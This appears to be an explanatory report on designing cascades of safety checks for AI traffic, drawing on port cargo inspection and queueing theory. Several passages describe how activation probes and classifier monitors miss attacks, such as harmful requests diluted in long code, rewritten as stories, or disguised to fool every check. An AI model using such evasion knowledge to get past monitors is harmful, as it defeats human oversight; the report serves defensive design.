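The researchers' method for finding the best thresholds closely follows the price rule. It starts by sending every prompt to the language model. It then returns prompts to the activation probe from either end of the score range, always choosing the end where each saved call adds the least error. Stopping at different points gives the best available trade-off between the number of language model calls and error.

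With an activation probe as the first stage and Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second, the best cascade sent about 8% of prompts to Flash and had a lower error than either stage alone. Past a certain point, sending more prompts to Flash increased the error, because the probe correctly classified some prompts that Flash got wrong. The study also reports that a cascade can beat Flash alone at roughly 1/50 of its cost.

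Calling the language model on 8% of equally long prompts would take about 1/12 as much compute as calling it on all of them, so the 1/50 figure may describe a cascade that escalates less, or one whose escalated prompts were unusually short. An appendix gives the escalation rate of the best cascade as about 3%, which is closer to the reported 1/50. The confidence intervals are also wide, and they overlap for most of the settings that the researchers compared.

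"Error" here is a weighted average in which a false positive on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a miss. With the weight on misses cut to a fifth, the same type of activation probe missed 16.7% of short attacks instead of 8.6%.

The two checks had different strengths when the researchers tested them separately:

| Type of attack | Missed by the activation probe | Missed by Gemini 2.5 Flash |
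|---|---|---|
| Short prompts | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Very long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversations that gradually turn harmful | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Requests rewritten as stories | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The result for long prompts depended on a special probe design. The researchers made these prompts by placing a harmful request before, after or among large amounts of code. A simple activation probe that averaged over the whole prompt missed 99% of them, because the harmless code diluted the signal. The version in the table instead looks for the most suspicious short stretch of the prompt. Training a more ordinary design on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

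Dilution is especially dangerous in a middle-band cascade because it can give a harmful prompt a very low first-stage score, and prompts with very low scores never get a second check. A harmful prompt that scores just below the boundary may still get one. The same problem applies to the requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote as stories. Flash would have caught about four in five of these, but only if the activation probe had escalated them. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

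#### Doing more work on hard inputs

A single classifier can apply the same idea internally. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, extended the usual activation probe with terms for combinations of activations:

score = *b* + Σ*w*ᵢ*a*ᵢ + Σ*w*ᵢⱼ*a*ᵢ*a*ⱼ + Σ*w*ᵢⱼₖ*a*ᵢ*a*ⱼ*a*ₖ + …

The first sum is the ordinary activation probe. The second covers pairs of activations, the third groups of three, and the full classifier goes up to groups of five. The researchers call it a truncated polynomial classifier because it can stop after any of these sums. After each sum, it converts the running score to a probability and stops if the probability is close enough to 0 or 1. Training adds one sum at a time and leaves the earlier ones fixed, so the shorter versions also work as classifiers.

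Most inputs stop early. With suitable settings, average computation was only slightly higher than for the ordinary activation probe, and performance was often on par with the full classifier's. But the full classifier was only slightly better than the probe on a large set of harmful and harmless prompts. It raised the F1 score, which combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of flags that are right, by between almost nothing and 1.4 points out of 100, depending on the guarded model. Accuracy improved by up to 10 points on a few categories, such as private information about individuals.

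Performance was much worse on ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot prompts of which about 7% are toxic. Only 44% of the full classifier's flags were correct, compared with 33% for the ordinary activation probe. Oldfield and colleagues attribute this mainly to different standards of what counts as harmful. For example, the classifier flagged a request for bikini wallpapers that ToxicChat labels harmless. The classifier's false positive rate of 8% would be acceptable only in a first stage.

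This method also starts from activations averaged over the whole prompt. The extra sums can't recover information lost in the averaging, so the classifier may have the same weakness on long prompts as the simple activation probe in the Gemini study.

### Escalating where the second check would help

Both rules above estimate the gain from the second check using the first-stage score alone. But the second check is useful only if it would do better than the first, and some exchanges are hard for both. A third, value-based rule is meant to predict the improvement directly. The table applies all three rules to invented exchanges, with a low threshold of 0.05, a middle band from 0.05 to 0.90, and perfect predictions for the value-based rule.

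| Exchange | First-stage score | Second stage would be | Low threshold | Middle band | Value-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly harmless question | 0.01 | Right | Answer | Answer | Answer |
| Disguised harmful request | 0.02 | Right | Answer | Answer | Escalate |
| Harmless question about poisons | 0.40 | Right | Escalate | Escalate | Escalate |
| Harmful request that also fools the second stage | 0.40 | Wrong | Escalate | Escalate | Don't escalate |
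| Openly harmful request | 0.97 | Right | Escalate | Refuse | Refuse |

The main attraction is the second row, where the first stage is confident and wrong.

Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, base their version on what they call delegation value:

delegation value = probability the second stage gives the correct answer − probability the first stage gives it

The value ranges from −1 to 1. In one of their examples, a user asks how to damage someone's car. The first stage confidently rates the conversation as low-stakes, and the second stage confidently and correctly rates it as high-stakes, so the value is about 1. In another, the first stage correctly gives a routine wrist scan report a score of 0.05, but the second stage wrongly rates it as high-stakes with near certainty. The value is −0.95, and escalating would replace a correct rating with a wrong one.

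If every mistake is equally harmful, delegation value is the gain *g* in the general rule. A provider that cares more about some mistakes than others would have to weight delegation value by the harm each mistake causes.

Delegation value depends on the correct answer, which a provider doesn't know when a query arrives. Pona and colleagues therefore run both checks on labelled examples, calculate the delegation value of each example, and train a second activation probe to predict it. This adds very little compute, but the predictions are rough. With the stronger of two second stages, the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings was 0.33, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

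#### Setting the threshold

The method escalates an exchange when its predicted value exceeds a threshold, which the researchers choose as follows:

1. They set aside labelled examples that played no part in training and divide them into two groups.
2. They try up to 100 thresholds on the first group and discard any that another threshold beats on both escalation rate and error.
3. They test the remaining thresholds on the second group, starting with the one that escalates least. Each test asks whether the data rule out a true escalation rate above the budget. They stop at the first threshold that fails.
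4. Of the thresholds that passed, they choose the one with the lowest error on the first group.

The procedure guarantees that

probability(true escalation rate ≤ *B*) ≥ 1 − δ

where δ is the accepted risk of failure, set at 10% in the experiments. The guarantee requires a safety margin. With a budget of 35% and about 555 examples in the second group, as in the study, a threshold passes only if it escalates no more than about 32% of them.

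The procedure can also work the other way round, guaranteeing a minimum accuracy and then minimising escalations. In 500 random splits of the data, with a target of 80% accuracy, the method missed the target 5.6% of the time, compared with 43.6% for choosing a threshold that appeared to meet the target on the same examples. But the guaranteed method escalated 45% of exchanges on average instead of 21%, and in about a third of the trials it found no threshold it could certify.

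#### How much it gained

The study used four sets of examples: conversations about online harm, clinical notes, doctor-patient dialogues, and exchanges in which a model uses software tools. The test portion contained 1,586 examples. About half the examples in each set were high-stakes.

The baseline was a method from McKenzie and colleagues, who collect a batch of exchanges, rank them by first-stage score, escalate a fixed percentage closest to the median, and average the two checks' scores. They use the median because their activation probe's scores are not reliable as probabilities, so a score of 0.5 isn't necessarily where the probe is most uncertain. The method often matched a language model's performance with a third to a half of the compute. But it needs the whole batch before it can select any exchange for escalation, and it always escalates the same percentage.

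With a budget of 35%, the value-based rule beat this baseline by 4.0 points of AUROC and 2.8 points of accuracy. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a check gives a randomly chosen harmful example a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would score 50 points and a perfect check 100. Half of the test examples were reserved for choosing thresholds and accuracy was measured on the other 793, so the gain in accuracy amounts to about 22 more correct verdicts.

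Nearly all of the gain came from predicting value. When the researchers used predicted values to fill a fixed quota from each batch, the gain was almost the same, at 3.8 and 2.8 points. The calibrated threshold mainly adds the guarantee and the ability to decide about each exchange as it arrives.

The rule helped more when the second stage was poor. With a small second-stage model that was worse overall than the first stage, the gains were 4.4 points of AUROC and 6.6 points of accuracy. The method escalated only about 35% of exchanges, even with a limit of 80%, because further escalations would have made the results worse. This matches the general rule's prediction that a provider should sometimes leave capacity unused.

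It is less clear that the value-based rule would beat a single low threshold in practice, because the study doesn't compare them. The median is a reasonable dividing line when half of the examples are high-stakes. In real traffic, the median exchange is harmless, so the baseline would send questions about homework and recipes to the expensive check and skip the most suspicious exchanges. McKenzie and colleagues say they wouldn't recommend the baseline for a deployed system.

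### How far the guarantee holds

The guarantee assumes that future exchanges come from the same distribution as the calibration examples, but ordinary changes in use can break this assumption. Suppose a threshold escalates half of all questions about computer security and 4% of everything else. If security questions are 2% of traffic, the escalation rate is 4.9%. If a new product for security staff raises their share to 6%, the rate rises to 6.8%, and the second stage receives over a third more work.

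A provider can correct this fairly easily by counting escalations in recent traffic and adjusting the threshold every day. A change in accuracy is harder to detect because measuring accuracy, unlike counting escalations, requires correct labels showing which exchanges are harmful.

The 500 trials don't test this problem because each one divided the same data at random, so the calibration and evaluation examples always resembled each other. A harder test would leave a whole category of examples out of calibration and then evaluate the system on it. *False Floors* (2026) compares the two kinds of test for systems that choose which model should answer a query, and argues that safety evaluations of such systems fail when the distribution shifts. It also cites attacks that manipulate the choice of model to get around safeguards.

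Adversaries deliberately change the distribution of queries. The value predictor learns from cases in which the second stage corrected the first, so it can detect the first stage's confident mistakes only when they resemble those cases. A new jailbreak may fool the first stage in a way those cases don't cover. An attacker can also search for wording that gives a low predicted value. Because the predictor and the first stage both use the guarded model's activations, a query disguised to fool one may well fool the other.

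The balanced test sets are a separate problem. If 1 in 100,000 exchanges is harmful, a system that flags nothing is 99.999% accurate, so a guarantee of 80% accuracy is worthless. AUROC doesn't change with the base rate, but a system can have a high AUROC and still perform poorly at the low false positive rates that providers need. The activation probe that caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations at a 1% false positive rate had an average AUROC above 91 points.

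If a provider trained the value predictor on ordinary traffic, nearly all of the corrections in its data would be harmless exchanges that the second stage cleared. The predictor would learn to find false alarms unless the provider gave the rare misses much more weight. To find those misses, the provider would also have to run the second stage on some exchanges that the first stage classified as safe.

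A more useful guarantee would limit the miss rate. To show with 90% confidence that a cascade misses no more than 5% of harmful exchanges, a provider would need to test it on at least 45 such exchanges with no misses. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, finding 45 in a random sample would require labelling about 4.5 million exchanges. The provider could use examples from red-teaming instead, but the guarantee would then cover only attacks like the ones its red-teamers tried.

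## Combining several checks, as ports do with cargo

A provider with two checks only has to decide which exchanges to escalate, but one with three or more also has to choose the order of the checks and can send different exchanges to different checks. Operations researchers studied this problem in the 2000s for US seaports, which wanted to find nuclear material in shipping containers without opening every one.

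### Inspection as a decision tree

In these models, inspectors read one sensor at a time. After each reading, they release the container, apply another sensor or open it. Opening costs the most, and in most models it finds any threat inside. A complete plan covers every possible sequence of readings and can be drawn as a tree with a branch for each result.

Stroud and Saeger, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, looked for the best tree in 2003 by listing the candidates. If each sensor only answers yes or no, the number of possible trees for *N* sensors is

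*T*(*N*) = 2 + *N* × *T*(*N* − 1)², with *T*(0) = 2

Two plans use no sensors, because they either release every container or open every container. Any other plan starts with one of the *N* sensors and needs a smaller plan for each of that sensor's two results. *Optimal sequential inspection policies* (Boros, Goldberg and colleagues, 2010) gives the total number of plans for four sensors as 1,079,779,602.

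Stroud and Saeger considered only trees in which every sensor matters and a more suspicious reading never makes a container look safer. That left 11,808 trees for four sensors but more than 263 million for five, according to *Experimental Analysis of Sequential Decision Making Algorithms for Port of Entry Inspection* (Anand, Madigan and colleagues, 2006).

In one test case from *Large Scale LP Model for Finding Optimal Container Inspection Strategies* (Boros, Fedzhora and colleagues, 2006), the four sensors cost $0.32, $0.92, $57 and $176 per container, and opening a container cost $600. The plan had to find at least 81.5% of dangerous containers. The best decision trees cost $13.56 per container on average. These trees used the two cheapest sensors on every container, the $57 sensor on 14% and the $176 sensor on 2%. Other trees combined the readings by the same logic but started with an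 expensive sensor, and the worst of these cost more than $148 per container.

A port also has to guess how likely a bomb is and how much damage it would do. Anand and colleagues tested how much these guesses matter by varying them and the cost of a false positive over wide ranges. With three sensors, only three of the 60 candidate trees were ever the best.

The choice among those three depended on the base rate. When the chance of a bomb was 3 in 100 million, the best tree was usually one that opened a container if it failed one particular sensor or both of the others. At about 5 in a million, the best tree was usually one that opened any container that failed at least one sensor. The thresholds mattered more. When the researchers varied those too, 15 different trees were best with three sensors and 244 with four, so choosing the order before the thresholds is risky.

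### An example with three checks

Suppose a port has these three checks, and opening a container costs $600:

| Check | Cost per container | Dangerous containers marked | Harmless containers marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | $1 | 90% | 20% |
| Radiation sensor | $5 | 90% | 10% |
| X-ray scan | $50 | 95% | 5% |

Suppose also that the checks make independent errors, so a mistake by one doesn't help predict a mistake by another. If the port opens a container only when all three checks mark it, it finds 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 77.0% of dangerous containers and opens 0.1% of harmless ones. The order makes no difference to either figure, but it changes the cost:

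| Order | Average cost per container |
|---|---|
| Documents, radiation, X-ray | $3.60 |
| Radiation, documents, X-ray | $6.70 |
| Radiation, X-ray, documents | $10.61 |
| Documents, X-ray, radiation | $11.65 |
| X-ray, documents, radiation | $50.70 |
| X-ray, radiation, documents | $50.86 |

Dangerous containers are so rare that harmless ones account for practically all of the cost. If *c*₁, *c*₂ and *c*₃ are the costs of the checks in order, and *f*₁, *f*₂ and *f*₃ their false positive rates, the average cost is

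*c*₁ + *f*₁*c*₂ + *f*₁*f*₂*c*₃ + 600*f*₁*f*₂*f*₃

Swapping two neighbouring checks in this formula shows that the one with the lower *c*/(1 − *f*) should go first. This ratio is the check's cost per harmless container cleared, which is $1.25 for documents, $5.56 for radiation and $52.63 for X-rays.

Suppose the port can spend $8.30 per container. Skipping the documents and opening every container that both the radiation sensor and the X-ray mark would find 85.5% of dangerous containers, but would cost $13.00 per container. The best single tree within the budget finds 77.0% and costs $3.60, which leaves $4.70 per container unspent.

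The port can do better by choosing a plan at random for each container. If half of the containers go through the $3.60 plan and half through the $13.00 plan, the average cost is exactly $8.30 and the port finds 81.2% of dangerous containers. A smuggler also can't know in advance which plan a container will face.

### The linear programme

Boros, Fedzhora and colleagues turned the search for the best mixture into a linear programme, a type of optimisation problem that computers can solve even when it is very large. For each tree *D*, let *x*(*D*) be the share of containers that the port sends through it. Let Δ(*D*) be the share of dangerous containers it finds, *C*(*D*) its average cost, and *U*(*s*, *D*) the share of containers it sends to sensor *s*. The problem is to

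maximise Σ Δ(*D*)*x*(*D*)

subject to

- Σ *C*(*D*)*x*(*D*) ≤ *B*
- Σ *U*(*s*, *D*)*x*(*D*) ≤ *K*(*s*) for every sensor *s*
- Σ *x*(*D*) = 1, with every *x*(*D*) ≥ 0

In words, the port finds as many dangerous containers as it can while keeping the average cost within a budget *B* and the load on each sensor within its capacity *K*(*s*). The last line ensures that every container goes through some tree.

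With only a budget limit, the best mixture needs at most two trees, and each limit on a sensor's capacity can add one more. The solution also shows how much a larger budget would help. In the example above, each extra dollar between $3.60 and $13.00 lets the port find another 0.91% of dangerous containers. The threshold λ in the general rule for escalation similarly measures the gain from one additional expensive check.

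With four sensors and seven possible ranges for each reading, there are more than 10⁵⁰ trees, too many to list. Boros and colleagues worked with paths instead. A path is one sequence of readings followed by a decision to release or open the container. The programme sets how many containers follow each path, and its constraints ensure that the containers at each sensor split in the proportions that sensor actually produces. The resulting problem had about 133,000 variables, and a desktop computer of the time solved it in 33 minutes.

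In the test case with four sensors, using up to seven thresholds per sensor cut the cost from $13.56 to $12.07 at the same detection rate. Most of the benefit probably came from the finer readings. The best plan with one fixed threshold per sensor also mixed two trees, sending 92.1% of containers through one and 7.9% through the other, but it cost $16.75.

A small example in slides by Boros, *Large Scale LP Models for Finding Optimal Container Inspection Strategies*, shows why finer readings help. A port opens containers with high readings on one sensor and sends the rest to a second. It finds 96% of dangerous containers and opens 19% of harmless ones. Adding a second, lower threshold on the first sensor lets the port release the 10% of harmless containers with the lowest readings. The port still finds 96% of dangerous containers, but it opens only 18% of harmless ones and the second sensor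 checks fewer containers. The Gemini cascade uses the same idea by sending only the middle band of scores to a language model.

Later researchers set the thresholds and the order of tests together. Young, Li and colleagues (2015) do this to minimise both cost and delay in *Multi-Objective Optimization of a Port-of-Entry Inspection Policy*. Madigan, Mittal and Roberts (2011) combine a faster search through trees with numerical methods for setting thresholds. According to a summary of a related research grant on Grantome, problems with up to 20 tests are feasible to solve. Computing a good plan is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle for an AI provider with four or five checks.

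### Eleven layers against a nuclear weapon

Wein, Wilkins and colleagues (2006), in *Preventing the Importation of Illicit Nuclear Materials in Shipping Containers*, model a whole security system against an adversary who studies it. It has 11 layers:

- Three layers come before any scan: a voluntary certification scheme for shippers, a mechanical seal on the container, and software that looks for suspicious paperwork.
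- Four tests follow at the foreign port: a neutron detector, a gamma-ray detector, a gamma-ray image of the contents, and a search by hand.
- The same four tests are available again at the US port.

The government chooses its plan first. The smugglers then choose how much shielding to put around the weapon, whether to use a 20-foot or a 40-foot container, and whether to use a certified shipper. The government wants the plan with the highest detection probability against the smugglers' best response:

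maximise over plans [ minimise over smugglers' choices (probability of detection) ]

The plan also has to keep cargo moving. At the foreign port, 99% of containers must finish the tests within six hours, and at the US port 95% must finish within four. Stricter thresholds cause more false alarms, so the port needs more machines and search teams to meet these time limits. The model therefore accounts for congestion mainly as the cost of adding them.

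The US policy at the time was to scan only containers that the software had flagged. Wein and colleagues estimate that this would catch a shielded weapon only about 10% of the time. They assume that the seal reveals tampering 5% of the time and that the software flags 5% of the remaining weapons sent through an uncertified shipper. The most the system can catch is then

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.75%

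Better scanners can't raise this figure, because the other weapons never reach the scanners. The two 5% figures are rough guesses, though the researchers say they tried to err on the high side.

The smugglers' best choice is a heavily shielded weapon in a 20-foot container full of steel, sent through an uncertified shipper. The shielding hides the weapon from both radiation detectors, and the steel blocks the gamma-ray image. To find it, the port has to scan even containers that the software doesn't flag and open any that the gamma rays can't penetrate. In the model, this can catch every weapon, at a cost of $1.8 billion a year at US ports or $11 billion at foreign ports. More powerful X-ray machines would roughly halve the cost, because inspectors would open fewer containers.

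The model optimistically assumes that analysts notice a weapon whenever the image shows one. ABC News once tested the system by shipping depleted uranium in a lead-lined steel pipe. The analyst missed it, although the object was clearly visible when the image was reviewed later.

### Whether the screening is worth its cost

Merrick and McLay (2010), in *Is Screening Cargo Containers for Smuggled Nuclear Threats Worthwhile?*, question even basic radiation screening. Their main estimates are that 1 container in 2 billion carries material for a dirty bomb (which spreads radioactive material with ordinary explosives), that half of such shipments that get through lead to an attack, and that an attack costs $40 billion. The sensor costs $6 per container, detects 80% of threats and gives a false alarm for 2.5% of harmless containers.

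After an alarm, the chance of a threat is still only about 1 in 62 million. The expected loss from releasing the container is

(1 / 62 million) × 0.5 × $40 billion ≈ $320

Opening it costs $600, including the delay to the cargo, so the port is better off releasing it. If an alarm never changes what the port does, its only value is as a deterrent.

Without screening, the expected loss is $10 per container. With screening it is $16, including $6 for the sensor. Screening therefore pays if smugglers would make at least 1.6 times as many attempts without it. But this assumes that alarms deter smugglers even if the port ignores them. If the port had to open every container that set off an alarm, the total would be about $24, and the break-even factor would be 2.4. The model in *Deterring the Smuggling of Nuclear Weapons in Container Freight Through Detection and Retaliation* suggests that inspecting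 only some containers may not deter smugglers unless the government can credibly threaten costly retaliation.

Much of the disagreement with Wein and colleagues comes from how much damage they assume an attack would do. They consider a nuclear weapon and cite an estimate of $1 trillion for an explosion at a major US port. With Merrick and McLay's other figures unchanged, screening and opening containers would pay for itself without any deterrence if an attack cost more than about $117 billion. However, terrorists are probably less likely to obtain a nuclear weapon than material for a dirty bomb, so a fair comparison would also use a lower probability of attack. There isn't enough data to settle either the cost or the probability.

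### When checks fail together

The most important assumption in these models is that the checks make errors independently. This lets researchers multiply the error rates, which quickly makes a combination of checks look extremely accurate. Boros, Goldberg and colleagues note that most studies of port inspection make this assumption.

Merrick and McLay show that treating false alarms as independent can greatly overstate the chance that a container holds a threat. Most false alarms come from ceramic tiles and some other ordinary goods that are slightly radioactive. If false alarms were independent, five in a row would raise the chance of a threat from 1 in 2 billion to about 1 in 60. But a container of tiles is likely to set off every scan, so five alarms leave the chance at about 1 in 62 million, the same as after one.

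The worked example has the same weakness. If the other two checks mark every harmless container that the X-ray marks, the port opens 5% of harmless containers instead of 0.1%. If, in addition, the document check marks every harmless container that the radiation sensor marks, the average cost rises from $3.60 to $37.

Shared misses are more dangerous when a provider acts on an alarm from any one check. Suppose 5% of attacks use a disguise that fools every check, and each check independently misses 10% of the remaining attacks. Each check then misses 14.5% of attacks when tested alone. The table compares the true combined miss rate with the one a provider would predict by multiplying the checks' individual miss rates.

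| Number of checks | Predicted miss rate | True miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 2.1% | 6.0% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 0.006% | 5.0% |

Checks after the second add very little. The true rate can get worse over time, because attackers who hear about the disguise will start using it, and if they all do, the five checks together will catch nothing.

By contrast, in a cascade that acts only when every check flags a query, misses do less damage when they overlap, but false positives do more, because the later checks no longer correct the earlier ones. A provider therefore needs to know which kinds of error overlap as well as how much.

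The linear programme needs only the share of harmless and dangerous containers that would follow each path, so it can handle sensors whose errors are related, but Boros, Fedzhora and colleagues had no data on how they were related. *Multilevel, threshold‐based policies for cargo container security screening systems* also allows for dependent sensors, by choosing which combinations of results should raise an alarm. Real data on dangerous containers are especially scarce, and Boros remarks in the slides that nobody had yet seen a dangerous container.

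### Applying this to AI checks

A provider might use a topic filter, an activation probe, a fine-tuned classifier, a reasoning monitor and human review. Human review corresponds to opening the container, and the other four checks correspond to the sensors. If each of those four gives a yes or no, there are about a billion possible decision trees, but Boros and colleagues needed only 1,264 variables for a problem of that size.

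The rule for ordering checks also applies when the provider acts only if all of them agree. The topic filter and the activation probe use so little compute that their order hardly matters, while the reasoning monitor should usually come late. A tree also lets the provider choose the next check based on earlier results. For example, the provider could send a biology question with a low probe score to the classifier, and one with a high score straight to the reasoning monitor.

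Wein and colleagues also advise opening containers that a scan can't penetrate. Similarly, a provider could escalate text that its initial checks can't interpret, such as a message in an unusual code, instead of treating a low score as evidence that the text is safe. The amount of extra screening would depend on how much ordinary traffic is equally hard to read.

Other parts of the comparison are weaker. A human reviewer can misjudge a conversation, whereas in the port models, opening a container generally gives the correct answer. Review also takes longer than most users would wait, so it is more useful for acting on accounts afterwards than for deciding whether to answer a query. Random mixing still makes the best use of a fixed budget, but a user whose query is screened under the stricter plan can resend it and may get the lighter one.

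The checks' errors are unlikely to be independent. Two classifiers trained on the same artificial examples may miss the same requests. Combining different kinds of checks helps, as Anthropic found with its activation probe and text classifier, but they can still share a weakness. In the Gemini study, both the activation probe and the language model missed far more requests when they were rewritten as stories.

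AI providers can measure this better than ports can, because red-teamers can produce thousands of attacks. A provider could run all four automated checks on the same attacks and on a sample of ordinary traffic, then count how often each of the 16 possible combinations of results occurs. This requires estimating 30 rates, 15 for harmful exchanges and 15 for harmless ones, compared with eight if the checks were independent.

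No AI study appears to have reported these counts for a system with this many checks, or used them to find the best tree. None appears to have tested how the overlap changes once attackers look for a single disguise that fools every check.

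## Waiting times and capacity

A second stage with enough capacity on average can still keep users waiting, because queries don't arrive evenly. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, relates waiting time to the number of machines and how busy they are.

### The standard queue

The standard model has one line and several servers. A server is anything that handles one job at a time, such as an airport scanner. An AI processor can usually check several exchanges at once, so a server here means the capacity to check one. Let *R* be the number of escalated exchanges that arrive each second, *S* the average number of seconds a check takes, and *N* the number of servers. The load is

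*A* = *R* × *S*

*A* is the number of servers needed just to keep up. Utilisation, the share of checking capacity in use, is *A*/*N*. The queue has a stable average length if utilisation is below 100%, and otherwise grows without limit.

The model assumes that exchanges arrive independently at a constant average rate. It also assumes that the length of a check follows an exponential distribution, in which most checks are short and a few are much longer. The probability that an exchange has to wait is then given by the Erlang C formula, named after an engineer who studied telephone exchanges:

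*P* = *T* / (*T* + Σ *A*ᵏ/*k*!), where *T* = (*A*ᴺ/*N*!) × *N*/(*N* − *A*)

The sum runs from *k* = 0 to *N* − 1. The average wait, counting the exchanges that don't wait at all, is

*W* = *P* × *S*/(*N* − *A*)

The number of spare servers, *N* − *A*, is in the denominator, so the wait rises steeply as the last few servers fill up.

### A worked case

Suppose a provider handles 10,000 exchanges a second and escalates 5.5% of them, the rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured at Anthropic. The second stage then receives 550 exchanges a second. If each check takes 0.4 seconds on average, the checks keep an average of 220 servers busy.

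With 230 servers, about 39% of escalated exchanges have to wait. Those that do wait 40 milliseconds on average, which works out at 16 milliseconds over all escalated exchanges. About 1 in 100 waits longer than 150 milliseconds. These delays are small next to the check itself, but small changes in the escalation rate have a large effect:

| Escalation rate | Utilisation of 230 servers | Share that wait | Average wait |
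|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0% | 87.0% | 2% | 0.3 ms |
| 5.5% | 95.7% | 39% | 16 ms |
| 5.6% | 97.4% | 59% | 39 ms |
| 5.7% | 99.1% | 85% | 170 ms |
| 5.75% or more | 100% or more | Eventually all | Grows without limit |

A rise in total traffic has the same effect. At an escalation rate of 5.5%, the second stage falls behind once traffic passes about 10,450 exchanges a second, only 4.5% above normal.

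The queue is also slow to clear after a surge. If traffic runs 20% above normal for ten minutes, the second stage receives 660 exchanges a second but can check only 575. By the end, 51,000 exchanges are waiting, and a new arrival waits about 89 seconds. When traffic returns to normal, the second stage can check only 25 more exchanges a second than it receives, so the queue takes another 34 minutes to clear.

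Ten more servers would cut the normal average wait from 16 milliseconds to about 2.5. Larger systems also have shorter waits than smaller ones at the same utilisation. If the provider divided its traffic and servers equally among ten separate regions, each would have 23 servers at the same 95.7% utilisation, but the average wait would rise to about 0.3 seconds because queries waiting in one region couldn't use free servers in another.

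### Long conversations

Checks of long conversations take longer, and this variation lengthens the queue even if the average check time stays the same. Let *V* be the variance of the check times divided by the square of their average. A standard approximation is

average wait ≈ *W* × (1 + *V*)/2

The exponential distribution has *V* = 1, which leaves *W* unchanged. If every check took exactly 0.4 seconds, *V* would be 0 and the wait would halve to 8 milliseconds. If instead 95% of checks took 0.2 seconds and 5% took 4.2 seconds, the average would still be 0.4 seconds, but *V* would be 4.75. The average wait would then be about 45 milliseconds, because short exchanges would get stuck behind long ones.

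A provider could reduce the variation by checking only part of each long conversation, but an attacker could then put the harmful content in the unchecked part.

### How long published checks take

Guard models, which are language models trained to check other models' traffic, usually take less than a tenth of a second to classify a text. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports 50 to 90 milliseconds for separate classifiers with 7 to 9 billion parameters. An activation probe took 26 milliseconds when that included running the language model, but added only about 4 milliseconds when it reused computation from a model that was already running. *RealGuard* (2026) reports 29 milliseconds for Meta's Llama Guard 3 and 27 to 57 milliseconds for its own three models. These figures come from different hardware and texts of different lengths, so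 they are only roughly comparable.

A check is much slower when the model has to write a long output, because a language model produces its output one token at a time. In the *RealGuard* comparison, Roblox Guard wrote about 54 tokens per verdict and took 244 milliseconds, while Llama Guard 3 wrote about three tokens. In *Protect* (2025), the model writes the verdict first, so the system can act on it after a median of 65 milliseconds for text, without waiting for the explanation.

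That doesn't work for a check that has to reason before deciding. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) describes a guard model that generates arguments that a prompt is safe and that it is unsafe, then weighs them. It handled 1.5 prompts a second on one Nvidia H100 processor, compared with 15 for a version without reasoning. At those speeds, the 550 exchanges a second in the worked case would need at least 365 processors with reasoning, or 37 without.

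Some requests can also take much longer than the median. One version of *Reflex-Guard* (2026), a lightweight prompt filter, had a median latency of 41 milliseconds, but 1% of requests took more than 326 milliseconds. If a first stage with those times checked 10,000 exchanges a second, about 100 users a second would wait that long.

*Persona Guardrail* (2026) aims to finish 90% of checks within 100 milliseconds. As the load on one processor rose from 5 to 50 queries a second, the 90th-percentile latency rose only from 57 to 61 milliseconds. The queueing formulas predict such a small increase for a system well below full utilisation, so results from that range are of little use for predicting latency near the limit. The test also capped each text at 4,096 tokens, which removed the long conversations that cause the most delay.

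### Airport checkpoints

Gilliam (1979), in *An Application of Queueing Theory to Airport Passenger Security Screening*, used queueing formulas to design checkpoints for a large new airport in the Middle East. Gilliam argued that simple formulas suit checkpoints unusually well because a checkpoint must always be open, its procedure doesn't vary, and passengers have no practical alternative to queueing. The formulas fit AI screening less well because check times vary with the length of the conversation, and a user tired of waiting can resend the query or go to another provider.

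Later studies combined the queue with the choice of whom to search. In *A Sequential Stochastic Security System Design Problem for Aviation Security*, the airport first buys devices within limits on money and floor space. It then decides how to screen each passenger on arrival, using a risk level from a prescreening system. The aim is to maximize the total security from these screening decisions over a fixed period.

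McLay, Lee and Jacobson (2010), in *Risk-Based Policies for Airport Security Checkpoint Screening*, also assign passengers to screening resources one at a time. This is difficult because the airport doesn't know who will arrive next, and a thorough search used on a medium-risk passenger now may not be available for a high-risk passenger ten minutes later. An AI provider similarly has to reserve processors in advance and then decide about each exchange without seeing the next one.

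#### Balancing detection against time

Lee and Jacobson (2011), in *The impact of aviation checkpoint queues on optimizing security screening effectiveness*, model a checkpoint with several security classes, each with its own devices and queue. If passengers arrive at a rate *R*, a share *p* of them go to a class, and that class can screen *M* passengers a minute, the average time a passenger spends there is

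1/(*M* − *Rp*)

Jacobson (2012), in *Dynamic, Risk-Based Aviation Security Screening Policy Performance Analysis Using Simulation*, gives an example with two classes. The fast class screens three passengers a minute and detects 75% of threats. The thorough class screens one a minute and detects 90%. Passengers arrive at 2.5 a minute. The formula gives these averages:

| Share sent to the thorough class | Average time for all passengers |
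|---|---|
| 18% | 1.2 minutes |
| 30% | 1.8 minutes |
| 38% | 8.0 minutes |
| 40% or more | Grows without limit |

The first row is the fastest possible arrangement. Sending 30% to the thorough class adds little time, so an airport that cared about detection would probably accept it. Going from 30% to 38% adds over six minutes for a small gain in detection.

Lee and Jacobson also developed a dynamic policy, which recalculates the assignment each time a passenger arrives. It estimates how many people are in each queue, then minimises a weighted sum that includes missed threats and time in the system. Raising the weight on time sends fewer passengers to the thorough class when its queue is long.

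Jacobson compared this two-class system with a selective one, in which everyone goes through the first check and some go on to a second. The selective system is closer to an AI cascade. In simulations with 1,000 passengers, it generally detected more threats, while the two-class system was faster. But when the policy was based only on time, the selective system sent nobody to the second check and lost its advantage in detection.

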